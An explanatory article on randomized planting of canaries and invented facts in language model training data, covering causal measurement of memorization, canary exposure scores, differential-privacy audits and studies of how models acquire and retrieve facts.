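# Randomized planting of facts in training data to measure its effect on language models

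## Training data, model behaviour and the question of cause

Randomized planting is an experimental method for measuring how a piece of training text affects a language model. Researchers take a text whose history they control and randomly decide whether, when and how many times to insert it into the model's training data. They then measure how much of the text the model retains and whether the model behaves differently. The method is relevant to copyright and privacy disputes, where it matters whether a model learned a particular book or address. It is also relevant to benchmark scores, which mean little if the model trained on the answers. These are all questions about cause, and a model's output alone does not show what caused it.

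### How a language model trains

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Their example model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and less to other words. If "all" comes next, the model assigns 0.77 to "the" as the following word. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next in the training text.

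The probability of the two-word continuation "all the" is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Over a long document such products become very small, so researchers take the logarithm of each probability and add the results. The natural logarithms of 0.44 and 0.77 are −0.82 and −0.26. Their sum, −1.08, is the log-likelihood of the continuation, and dividing it by the two tokens gives −0.54 nats per token. A nat is the unit for natural logarithms, as a bit is for logarithms to base 2. The closer this average is to zero, the more predictable the text is for that model.

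Log-likelihood can reveal very small changes. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) inserted real documents into the training of OLMo 2, an open model with a billion parameters, and found that a single exposure raised a document's log-likelihood by an average of 0.0221 nats per token. That multiplies the probability of a typical token by about 1.022, so 0.44 would become 0.45, a change nobody reading the model's output would notice. Over a document of a thousand tokens, though, the gains add up to 22.1 nats, which makes the whole document roughly four billion times as probable as before.

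Training proceeds in small steps. In the standard procedure, as Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, set it out, the training program shuffles the texts, divides them into batches and goes through the batches once. For each batch it computes a loss, which is essentially the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, and the gradient of that loss, which records how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly. It then updates the parameters:

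θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η · ∇L(θₜ₋₁, Bₜ)

Here θ stands for the parameters, Bₜ for the batch at step t, ∇L for the gradient and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. In the OLMo 2 run, each batch contains 512 chunks of 4,096 tokens, or about 2.1 million tokens, so a thousand-token document makes up about 1/2,000 of the batch.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's parameters that developers save at intervals during training. Researchers can use checkpoints to examine a model before and after it trained on a given text, or to restart training from the middle with altered data. A faithful restart also needs the optimizer state, which in most training programs consists of running averages of recent gradients, used to scale each step. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) point out that resetting this state gives the first few batches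 after the restart an unduly large effect. They also found that a model's ability to reproduce an inserted sequence peaked some 25 to 100 steps after the sequence appeared, probably because the running averages kept applying its gradient in later steps.

During training, the learning rate climbs through a short warm-up, stays on a plateau in some schedules, and then falls, usually to between 0 and 10% of its maximum, according to Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*. Other things equal, a text that arrives near the end therefore changes the parameters less than it would have earlier, but less training follows to overwrite it. Developers can choose a different schedule. Yano and colleagues kept the rate constant after warm-up, and their models predicted text slightly worse at the end of pretraining but scored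 somewhat better after fine-tuning. The results of an experiment on timing therefore depend partly on the schedule.

### From pretraining to post-training

Developers train a modern model in stages, and a planted item can enter at any of them. The stages differ greatly in the amount of data they use. The Allen Institute for AI pretrained Olmo 3, its open model family, on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and other text. Mid-training then used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and a further 50 or 100 billion tokens extended the length of text the model can handle (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*).

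The term "mid-training" has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically with more specialised data than pretraining and much more data than post-training. In the experiments relevant here, it means a late part of pretraining that uses selected data, usually while the learning rate falls towards zero.

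Post-training then turns a predictor of text into an assistant that follows instructions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example answers. In preference training, it trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and in reinforcement learning, it receives a reward for good answers, such as a correct solution to a math problem. The public mostly uses models that have gone through all these stages, so an effect that appears after pretraining but not after post-training may matter little in practice.

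### What would the model do had it not trained on this text?

Suppose a researcher gives a finished model the first half of the warranty disclaimer from a common software licence, and the model completes it word for word. The training data may have contained the disclaimer thousands of times, or legal boilerplate may be so predictable that a model trained only on other licences would have completed it just as well. The output is the same in both cases. Web text makes the two explanations harder to separate, because people often copy formulaic sentences. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) argues that studies of finished models cannot estimate most of the causal quantities in memorization. It gives the example that it is hard to tell whether a model memorized a sentence because the sentence is simple or because the data repeated it.

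Statisticians call this confounding. A third property (here simplicity) affects the outcome and is also correlated with the supposed cause (here repetition), so a plain comparison mixes their effects.

One response is to sort memorized texts by type. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) count a text as recited if the corpus holds at least six duplicates of it, and as reconstructed if it follows a repeating or incrementing pattern, such as a numbered list. They call the rest recollected. The recited texts include licences, liturgy and web-page boilerplate. These categories help predict memorization, but they are based on properties of the text and the corpus, so a licence with many copies counts as recited whether or not the model needed those copies to memorize it.

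Huang and colleagues show that the worry arises in practice. They examined texts that a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family could reproduce even though they seemed rare in its training data. By their count, 54% were templates whose variable part was already in the prompt, and 21% were variants of other texts, with different spacing, punctuation or wording. Another 17% followed an inductive pattern such as a number sequence, and 8% combined frequent phrases. One example is a verse from the Psalms that is rare in that exact form, although the verse itself is not. In some cases, a checkpoint saved before the model had trained on the text could already produce it or something close to it.

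An earlier checkpoint is a helpful but rough check, because the model also trained on everything else in the intervening batches and became a better predictor generally. The ideal comparison is a model at the same point in training, with the same history apart from the one text.

The theory of potential outcomes, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin developed, gives this wish an exact form. Each text has two outcomes: how well the model would predict it after training on it, and how well the same model would predict it without having done so. Lesci and colleagues define memorization as the difference:

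τ = Y(trained on the text at step g) − Y(never trained on the text)

where Y is, for instance, the log-likelihood at a chosen checkpoint. For any text in the training data, the run that actually took place gives the first term only. The second is the counterfactual. One could train again without the text, but Ettinger and colleagues put the computing bill for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model at about $2.75 million, with 56 days on 1,024 processors, and a separate run for every document is out of the question.

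In this definition, "without the text" may refer to one particular training run or to an average over many runs that shuffle the data differently. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) complain in *Position* that work on attributing behaviour to data often confuses the two, even though the answers can differ because data from late in training has more influence on the final model. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) alter training documents and then retrain from a checkpoint. They stress that a text can be one of several causes of a behaviour, and that the behaviour may remain after the text is removed.

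### Why a coin flip helps

Suppose, as an invented example, that half of a large set of sentences are boilerplate and half are odd. A model that has trained on none of them gives the boilerplate a log-probability of −1.0 nats per token and the odd sentences −3.0. One exposure to a sentence of either kind raises its log-probability by 0.1 nats per token.

Suppose the web contained all of the boilerplate and none of the odd sentences. The sentences in the training data would average −0.9 and the others −3.0. A researcher who compared them would report an effect of 2.1, which is twenty-one times too large. If the researcher instead flipped a coin to decide whether to include each sentence, about half of each kind would go in. The included sentences would then average −1.9 and the rest −2.0, and the difference would be the true effect of 0.1.

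The coin flip works because its result does not depend on any property of the sentence, whether that is simplicity, which a researcher might have measured and adjusted for, or something nobody thought to measure. It balances these properties between the two groups only on average. With eight sentences, most of the boilerplate may well land in one group, so experimenters need many items, or pairs of closely similar ones. The result is an average effect over the planted items, and the effect of any single item may differ from it a good deal.

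Researchers can also keep the text fixed and randomly choose which models train on it. *TRAP* (2026) expresses this comparison as the average log-probability of the text's tokens across models whose random share of the data included the text, minus the same average across models whose share did not. Both groups train on the same kind of data, so whatever a model would learn about the text from the rest of the corpus appears in both averages and cancels out. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) used such a comparison to filter out "common" memorization, such as memorization of general knowledge, which occurs whether or not any one document is in the training data.

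Randomized planting measures only the effect of texts that somebody planted. If a company's existing model reproduces a newspaper article that entered its training data through an ordinary web crawl, nobody randomized whether that article was included, so the experiments can show only what is likely in that case.

### Reciting, knowing and acting differently

"Effect" can mean several things, and experiments that measure different ones may seem to contradict each other when they do not.

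Recitation is the narrowest of these. The usual test is to give the model the beginning of a text and check whether it continues the text exactly. Prashanth and colleagues give it 32 tokens and require the next 32 to match. A model may be able to do this by following a general pattern, so it matters here too to compare the result with what happens without training on the text. *FictionalQA* (2025), which uses invented documents, reports almost no exact completions before training, and almost none at any point for documents kept out of training.

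Learning a fact is different from memorizing text, because a model that has learned a fact should still be able to produce it when the wording changes. Nadkarni and colleagues count a model as having learned that Paris is the capital of France if, given a sentence that stops before the answer, it picks Paris from a list of candidates. A model could pass this test without being able to reproduce any document about Paris, and a model that continues a memorized paragraph perfectly may still fail a question about its content.

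A model's conduct is what it does when nobody asks about the training text. Nadkarni and colleagues studied a modest case, gender bias in working out whom a pronoun refers to. Models do this better when the pronoun fits the stereotype of a profession. The researchers swapped the gender of pronouns in training documents that mentioned the professions, retrained, and looked for a change in the bias. Bigger claims about conduct need the same kind of evidence. For example, a model's ability to recite documents describing how an AI system behaves, or to answer questions about them, does not show that the documents will make the model behave that way.

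Log-likelihood is more sensitive than any of these tests. It can rise measurably even when the model does not recite the text, answer any question it couldn't answer before, or behave differently.

### What the evidence has to settle

The effect of a planted item may not last, because every later batch changes the parameters that stored it, and post-training changes them again. A measurement taken just after the exposure may therefore be a poor guide to the behaviour of the model that people use.

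The effect of timing is harder to establish. Biderman and colleagues recount that Pythia's developers expected models to memorize late data better but found no sign of this in their first experiments, and that others later confirmed it with better methods. They also cite a finding that models absorb data most readily 10 to 20% of the way through training, which does not quite fit with an advantage for late data. When a text appears late in training, the model is more capable, the learning rate is usually lower, and less training remains in which to forget the text. Researchers have to separate these factors before they can conclude that timing itself matters.

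The experiments are also limited by scale. The largest models that Wei and colleagues built for their planting experiments have 8 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens, whereas Llama 3, a commercial model no longer recent by 2026, was trained on 15 trillion. Few groups could afford to train a frontier model twice for comparison. Lesci and colleagues found that average memorization in the larger Pythia models could be predicted from the smaller ones, but Biderman and colleagues still consider it an open problem to predict which particular sequences a large model will memorize.

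Most questions people ask are about models that have already been trained, and for those only observational methods are available. Some track a model's performance across its checkpoints. Others, such as influence functions, use gradients to estimate what removing a training example would have changed. All of them rely on assumptions instead of random assignment. Planted items can test how closely the estimates from these methods agree with experiments, because the experimenters know which texts were added.

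## Canaries: random strings that measure memorization

A model can complete a licence it never trained on by drawing on other licences, but it can learn a randomly generated nine-digit number only from text that contains that number. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) used this to test for memorization by planting random strings in training data. These strings are called canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas.

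In their first, small trial, they added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to the Penn Treebank, five megabytes of financial news, and trained a model with about 600,000 parameters to predict the text one character at a time. When they prompted the model with "My social security number is 078-", it produced the remaining digits. The model was a recurrent network, a design that transformers have since replaced in most language models, but researchers still use the method.

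### From a blank to a score

The experimenter first writes a format with blanks, such as "The random number is" followed by nine empty places, and fills the blanks with random digits. The experimenter then inserts the sentence into the training data, once or many times, and trains the model exactly as it would be trained for real use. Finally, the experimenter computes how probable the model makes the planted sentence and every other sentence the format allows, and ranks the planted one among them.

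In one run the generator drew 281265017, and that number ranked first out of a billion, with a log-perplexity of 14.63 bits. (Log-perplexity is the negative base-2 log-likelihood, so lower means more probable.) The second-ranked number, 281265117, differs in one digit and had a log-perplexity of 18.56 bits, so the planted number was about 15 times as probable under the model.

The random draw serves the same purpose as the coin flip. Every nine-digit number had the same chance of being planted, so if training had no effect, the planted number would rank first only one time in a billion. The numbers that weren't drawn are the control group. The same model scores all the numbers, so the experimenter doesn't need to train a control model.

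Carlini and colleagues turn the rank into a canary exposure score:

score = log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

For nine digits there are 10⁹ possible strings, and log₂ of 10⁹ is 29.9. A canary at rank 1 scores 29.9 − 0 = 29.9 bits, the maximum. At rank 1,000,000 it scores 29.9 − 19.9, or about 10. At rank 500,000,000, halfway down, it scores 1, and in last place it scores 0. A typical canary that had no effect on the model therefore scores about 1. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses needed to find the canary by trying strings in the model's order. The maximum depends on the format (a four-digit canary cannot score above 13.3), so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how many strings were possible.

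Ranking a billion short strings is feasible with a small model. But one of the paper's other canaries consists of eight words from a vocabulary of 267,735, which allows about 2¹⁴⁴ versions, too many to rank. Researchers can instead estimate the score by drawing a random sample of the alternatives and finding the share that are at least as probable as the canary. If 8 in 1,000 are, the score is −log₂(0.008), or about 7. This method can't give a precise score when the canary is more probable than every alternative in the sample. With a sample of a million, that result shows only that the score is probably about 20 or higher.

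For those cases the researchers fit a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side, to the sampled log-perplexities and calculate how much of the curve lies beyond the canary. With nine-digit canaries, a statistical test on a million samples found no discrepancy between the curve and the data. The estimates can exceed the theoretical maximum, which helps distinguish a canary that ranks first narrowly from one that ranks first by a wide margin. But they are extrapolations, and nobody can check the far end of the curve when there are 2¹⁴⁴ possible strings.

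A model can also rank a canary first without reciting it unprompted. In the nine-digit run, the most probable first digit was 0, although the planted number starts with 2. Recovering the number required a search that extends the most probable partial strings first, which took about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. Across models trained in different ways, this search always succeeded when the estimated score was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

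### What the first experiments found

Memorization began early in training. When the canary was near the start of the data, the score jumped each time the model trained on it, then drifted, often downwards, until the next time. The score had reached 3 after one pass through the data and 8 after three. In a run on a twentieth of the Penn Treebank, small enough for the model to overfit quickly, the score peaked at the tenth pass, which was also when the model predicted unseen text best. This suggests that models can memorize even when developers don't train them for too long. Weight decay and dropout, two standard remedies for overfitting, did not stop memorization.

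Ordinary training choices, such as batch size, had a large effect on the score. Among models of one size that reached similar test loss, the average score was 9.0 with batches of 16 examples and 32.5 with batches of 128. A developer comparing only test loss would have had no reason to prefer either batch size.

The largest test involved Smart Compose, Google's system for suggesting how to finish a sentence in an email, which was trained on millions of users' messages. Carlini and colleagues planted phrases of five or seven random words between 1 and 10,000 times and trained on a billion word sequences. The rarest canaries left no measurable trace, and even 10,000 insertions raised the score only to 10. A score of 10 means that about one alternative phrase in a thousand was at least as probable as the canary. The paper describes such a canary as 1,000 times likelier than another random phrase,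 which is a looser claim than the ranking supports. In a much smaller English–Vietnamese translation model, trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, a single insertion had about the same effect as 10,000 in Smart Compose, and four were enough for complete memorization.

### How a score becomes a bound on privacy loss

Ranking canaries is similar to membership inference, in which an attacker decides from a model's outputs whether a text was in the training data. *A Note On Interpreting Canary Exposure* (Jagielski, 2023) explains the connection. Suppose an experimenter plants many canaries, withholds many strings of the same kind, and finds a median score of 3. An attacker could label a string "planted" whenever the model assigns it a higher probability than the median canary. This rule would label half of the canaries as planted, along with one in eight (2⁻³) of the withheld strings, so its true-positive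 rate would be four times its false-positive rate.

Differential privacy limits that ratio. A randomized training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

In words, adding or removing one person's data can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance δ. A smaller ε means stronger privacy. If δ is zero, no attacker's ratio of true to false positives can exceed e^ε, so a ratio of 4 shows that ε is at least ln 4, or 1.39. In general, ε ≥ ln 2 × (median score − 1). Jagielski adds that a real audit must allow for sampling error and, if each canary appears several times, divide the result by the number of copies, so ten copies of each canary would reduce 1.39 to 0.14.

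Training with such a guarantee usually involves capping the influence of each example's gradient and adding random noise. A proof then gives an upper limit on ε. When Carlini and colleagues trained this way, the score of a planted canary fell from 31 to between 1 and 3. It stayed that low even with so little noise that the proven limit on ε was a billion, which is too high to guarantee anything. Either the proven limit was far above the true ε or this canary was a weak test, and we can't tell which from this experiment.

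An audit gives a lower bound on ε. Estimating the probabilities in the definition directly takes hundreds of training runs, but *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run* (Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski, 2023) showed that one run with many canaries is enough. The auditor flips a coin for each canary to decide whether to include it, and trains the model once. The auditor then guesses that the highest-scoring canaries were included and the lowest-scoring ones were not, and may abstain on the rest. If training is ε-private, each guess is right with probability at most e^ε/(e^ε + 1), which is 73% for ε = 1 and 98% for ε = 4.

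Suppose 90 of 100 guesses are right. A 90% success rate corresponds to ε = 2.2, but after allowing for luck at 95% confidence, the auditor can conclude only that ε is at least about 1.6. If only half of the guesses are right, the auditor can conclude almost nothing, because the training may have been private or the canaries badly chosen. For an image classifier with a proven upper limit of 4 on ε, Steinke and colleagues obtained a lower bound of 1.8 when the auditor could inspect the weights throughout training.

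Later work has found weaknesses in these bounds. *Privacy Audit as Bits Transmission* (2025) points out that the one-run method does not generally reach the true ε, even for simple added noise with every setting tuned. Another problem is that auditors often try several numbers of guesses and report the best bound. *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias* (2026) repeated published one-run audits with a correction for this selection, and the bounds were 13 to 34% smaller.

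### Some strings are easier to detect than others

The strength of an audit depends on its canaries, and Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, suspected that random tokens were a poor choice. They added one secret token to the end of each of a set of ordinary conversations and fine-tuned ten models on them. The table gives the share of planted canaries they detected at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the withheld ones. The last column comes from separate audits of GPT-2, trained with a proven limit of ε = 4, and shows the lower bound on ε at 95% confidence, averaged over four set-ups.

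| Secret token | Detected, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Detected, Llama-3.2-1B | Audited ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.2% | 44.2% | 0.09 |
| Least probable according to the model | 7.2% | 39.2% | 0.23 |
| Rare in the fine-tuning data | 15.0% | 49.6% | 0.49 |
| Rarely follows the preceding token | 19.2% | 52.4% | 0.54 |
| New, added to the vocabulary for the test | 49.6% | 28.2% | 0.97 |

A new token was about twelve times as detectable as a random one on the Qwen model, but it was the least detectable of the five on the Llama model. Rare tokens were more detectable than random ones on both. Panda and colleagues conclude that developers who plant only random tokens will underestimate how much their models leak.

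Their audit bound of about 1 was the first useful one for a language model when the auditor sees only the finished model's output probabilities. The model trained on each canary roughly 100 times. The bound was zero when the model saw each canary only once, and also when it trained on every token of the text, as in pretraining, instead of on the secret token alone.

Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, checked the ranking in pretraining. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens, and ran ten experiments in the same training run. Rare tokens again leaked most, then the tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability, then random ones. Rare tokens gave some signal at doses of 1 and 4, while the other two kinds needed a dose of 16.

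They also tried a canary that contains no extra text. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, before processing it. For a random subset of the training data, the researchers added a little Gaussian noise to these numbers and kept a record of it. Afterwards they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the clean embeddings, g, and measured how well it lined up with the recorded noise, w:

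x = (g · w) / (σ‖g‖)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise. If the model never trained on w, then x follows a standard normal distribution. Training on w shifts the mean away from zero, which reveals the watermark. Among items with a single exposure, Gaussian watermarks were the easiest to detect, followed by rare tokens, while ordinary conversations gave no usable signal. The comparison is not quite even, because the two methods used different texts and the watermark test needs gradients, and therefore access to the weights, while the rare-token test needs only probabilities.

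### Does a canary behave like ordinary text?

The main objection to canaries is that they don't resemble ordinary text. They could overstate or understate how much a model memorizes prose, depending on whether it memorizes strange strings more or less readily. Carlini and colleagues chose strange strings on purpose, because memorizing a random number can't help a model predict other text, so any memorization they found was unintended. They recommend using strings far from the training data to estimate worst-case memorization and more typical strings to estimate the average.

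They also tested whether models memorize strings that nobody planted. They trained separate models on the emails of individual Enron employees and scored ten social security and credit card numbers that were already in the emails. The scores ranged from 10 to 52, and the search recovered three of the numbers. This is good evidence that planting does not cause the memorization. But a card number is a nearly random string of digits, so it resembles a canary much more than a paragraph of news.

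The best evidence on the objection comes from a Google paper, *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter model on the Enron emails by training a small set of added parameters. They compared random tokens, real emails, filled-in templates and text that a language model had written at various temperatures. A higher temperature makes the choice of each token more random. For each kind, they planted 3,000 items and withheld 3,000. Purely random tokens were weaker canaries than high-temperature text at doses of 1, 3 and 10. The best canaries for membership inference were close to gibberish, but more readable ones did best when the model had to complete a text from its first 50 tokens. Models with more trainable parameters memorized the more random strings better.

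The direction of the bias therefore changes with the test, the dose and the model's capacity, so a researcher can't apply a fixed correction. Punctuation also affects the score. In the original experiments, a number with dashes between its digits scored 11.1 after ten passes, while an unbroken number scored 6.1 to 7.5. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which studies canaries in fine-tuning, warns against reading such measurements as privacy guarantees for natural records.

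Failing to detect that a model trained on a piece of ordinary text doesn't show that the text had no effect. Bordt and Pawelczyk could not tell which conversations their model had trained on once, while Banaei and colleagues found a small gain after a single exposure. These results are compatible because averaging over many documents can reveal an effect that is too small to show whether the model trained on any particular one.

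Facts differ even more from canaries. A canary has only one wording, so even the highest score can't show whether a model would still produce a fact when the wording changes.

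## Planted facts: testing whether a model knows or only recites

To test whether a model has learned a fact or only a sentence, researchers plant the fact in the training data and then ask for it in words the data didn't contain. Real facts are a poor choice for this test. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) gives the example of Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, which a model may have extracted from a biography or learned from the same question in a quiz. Filtering out the question wouldn't settle which, because versions of it could remain in French or in broken English. An invented fact avoids this problem because the model can learn it only from the experimenters' own documents. They know every wording it trained on and can use a different one in the test.

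### A government on Mars

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024), Chang, Park and colleagues planted 120 invented passages in the pretraining data of OLMo, the predecessor of OLMo 2. GPT-4 wrote the passages, using encyclopedia entries as templates and replacing the people, places and events with fictional ones. The researchers resumed training from saved checkpoints, restored the optimizer state, and added the passages to the original batches of 2,048 sequences.

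One passage describes the Zorgon–Calidus government of Mars, which gave more power to the provinces, opened embassies on two of Jupiter's moons, Ganymede and Callisto, and signed a pact with Ganymede. Each passage comes with 15 probes, which are sentences with the ending removed. Five test memorization of the exact sentence, five test a paraphrase of it, and five test composition, which requires combining several sentences. That makes 1,800 probes in total. Here is one of each type for the Mars passage, abridged:

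| Probe | Text given to the model | Expected ending |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | "Mars … underwent significant political reform under" | "Zorgon's leadership" |
| Paraphrase | "Mars … experienced substantial political transformation during" | "Zorgon's leadership" |
| Composition | "… with the moons of Jupiter … a formal agreement termed" | "the Mars–Ganymede Pact" |

The researchers divided the passages into three groups of 40. The model trained on the first group ten times, once every 100 steps, with new wording each time. The second group followed the same schedule but with identical wording each time, and the model trained on the third group only once. Training then continued on ordinary data.

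### Measuring the gain and what remains of it

Chang and colleagues defined two measures, both based on the log-probability ℓ that the model assigns to the expected ending of a probe. The first, effectivity, is the immediate gain from one exposure:

effectivity = ℓ(at the peak) − ℓ(just before the exposure)

The peak is the highest value in the 50 steps after the exposure. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "Zorgon's leadership" has a log-probability of −12.0 before the model trains on the passage and peaks at −11.2 afterward. Effectivity is then 0.8 nats, so the ending has become about 2.2 times as probable.

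The second measure, which the paper calls retainability, is retention:

retention after t steps = [ℓ(t steps after the last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)] / [ℓ(at the last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)]

Suppose the log-probability rises from −12.0 to a peak of −8.0 after the tenth exposure, then falls to −10.4 over the next 1,000 steps. The model has kept 1.6 of the 4.0 it gained, so retention is 40%. Retention of zero means the model has lost the whole gain. The ratio becomes erratic when the model has gained almost nothing, because the denominator is close to zero, so the researchers removed outliers.

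The peak comes some steps after the exposure because of momentum, which carries the effect of past gradients into later updates and probably also delayed the peak for Huang and colleagues. At every step, OLMo's optimizer multiplies its running average of past gradients by 0.9 and adds the new gradient with a weight of 0.1. Ignoring the optimizer's other adjustments, it has applied 10% of a passage's gradient after one step, 65% after ten and 90% after 22. Less than 1% remains by step 50, so the researchers chose a window of that length. Without momentum, a window of one step would be enough.

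Choosing the highest of 50 readings probably inflates effectivity a little. Log-probability fluctuates from step to step, so the highest reading would usually be above the starting point even if the passage had no effect.

The log-probability of the endings jumped after each exposure and then fell until the next one. Memorization probes gained most, paraphrase probes less and composition probes least. When the wording changed from one exposure to the next, the gap between memorization and paraphrase probes almost disappeared. Identical repetition gave larger immediate gains on all three types, even the two that use different wording. Those gains also faded faster, and by step 2,000 the facts repeated identically and the reworded facts were at a similar level.

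### Memorized but not extractable

Chang and colleagues measured only log-probability, not what their models generate. Allen-Zhu and Li had already described models that memorized a text but could answer almost no questions about it. They created biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a birth date, birthplace, university, major, employer and place of work. For example, Anya Briar Forger studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta. They trained small models from scratch on only the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and then asked the same questions about the other half.

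In the companion paper, also called *Physics of Language Models* (2023), models trained on one biography per person answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. Models trained on five differently worded biographies per person, with the sentences in random order, answered 96.6% correctly. Larger models, longer training and different fine-tuning settings did not fix the low accuracy with a single biography. Adding the question-and-answer pairs to pretraining, instead of using them only in fine-tuning, raised accuracy to 86.6% even with one biography per person.

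Allen-Zhu and Li explain the difference by where the model stores the facts. They trained simple classifiers to read a person's attributes from the model's internal state at each word of the biography. The classifiers could read nearly all the attributes at the person's name when the wording had varied, but otherwise the information was spread over the other words. This makes sense if the model always trained on the university before the major and came to rely on it as a cue. A question about the major lacks that cue because it contains only the name.

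Training on varied biographies of some people also improved the models' answers about people with only one biography each. The models therefore learned something general about how to store such facts, as well as the facts themselves.

### Does varied wording help in ordinary training data?

A model trained only on biographies differs greatly from a commercial one, and Chang and colleagues, who used a natural corpus, found larger immediate gains from identical repetition. Lee, Huang and colleagues offer an explanation in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (2026). They planted 36 documents in the continued training of OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The documents were real papers, court opinions and medical case reports, all published after the training data's cutoff date, and a search of that data confirmed that they were absent.

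They compared three versions of the text: the original, a rotation of the original and nine paraphrases, and "auxiliary views", which present the same content as a blog post, a textbook chapter or a question-and-answer page. All three had the same total number of tokens. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model in the run closest to real pretraining, with 100 steps and batches of 1,024 sequences. The first column is the log-probability of phrases taken word for word from the originals, and the other two are scores on multiple-choice questions.

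| Planted text | Log-probability of exact phrases | Stated facts | Inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −16.30 | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| Original only | −10.00 | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| Original and paraphrases | −10.33 | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| Original, paraphrases and auxiliary views | −9.56 | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Auxiliary views only | −11.99 | 42.3% | 50.9% |

Paraphrasing made almost no difference here, but auxiliary views helped a good deal. Of the four treated models, the one that never trained on the originals assigned the lowest log-probability to their exact phrases but was the best at choosing correct answers. Multiple-choice questions test only whether a model recognizes an answer, not whether it can produce one. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds that these two abilities appear at different points in training, in a consistent order across model families and sizes.

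Paraphrasing did help with small batches. At 64 sequences per batch, the 7-billion-parameter model stopped improving after about 20 exposures to the original text and then got sharply worse, but it kept improving until about 40 exposures when the text was paraphrased. On inference probes, this advantage nearly vanished at 256 sequences per batch, probably because larger batches contain more general text, which also limits overfitting. Lee and colleagues point out that Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96 short sequences, while Chang and colleagues used batches of 2,048 longer ones. This difference probably explains part of the disagreement between the two earlier studies, but the batch-size test used only six documents. The two studies also differ in that Allen-Zhu and Li measured the answers a model gives after fine-tuning, while Chang and colleagues measured log-probability during pretraining.

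*AFCS* (2026) compares ways of generating extra training text from existing documents. Extracting the facts and writing new text around them improved answers to factual questions more than rewording the documents did, although the paper calls its evidence about the cause indirect. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), models with 360 million parameters trained on invented facts during pretraining, and their multiple-choice accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures.

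This kind of evidence is harder to interpret without planting. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that Pythia models answer questions about people and things more accurately when the training data mentions them often, and when the question uses a common name for them. But frequently mentioned people also appear in more kinds of text, so the correlation can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of variety.

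### When the model has learned the fact but cannot retrieve it

A model that gives a wrong answer may never have learned the fact, or may be unable to retrieve it from that prompt. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) separated the two explanations by training in two stages. They first trained one model on invented capitals written only as statements ("The capital of A is B"), and another on the same capitals written in five forms, including questions and commands. They then trained both models on new capitals, written only as statements.

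Both models completed over 99% of the new statements correctly. When the prompt was a list entry ("- Capital of X:"), a form that neither had trained on, the statements-only model got 0.0% right and the five-form model got 97.7%. The second stage was identical for both models, so the difference must come from what they learned before they trained on these facts. Quadrupling the second-stage training did not help the statements-only model.

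The first stage helped even when it taught false facts. Accuracy on the list entries was still 63.9% when the stage paired every country with another country's capital, and 90.0% when it covered currencies instead of capitals. The first stage helped less with the prompt "X's capital is", where accuracy rose only from 3.9% to 16.5%.

Jang and colleagues then replaced one internal state of the statements-only model, just before the answer, with the state that a successful prompt produces. Accuracy on the list entries rose from 0 to 96.3%, so the model had already stored the facts. Most of these experiments used a model with 410 million parameters, but the main contrast also appeared in larger models.

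Rewording the statements in the first stage barely helped. This seems to contradict Allen-Zhu and Li, but the two results probably concern different obstacles. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had been trained to answer questions, but their recall of a fact depended on the rest of the biography. The statements-only model could retrieve a capital from a sentence about the country, but had never been trained with a list.

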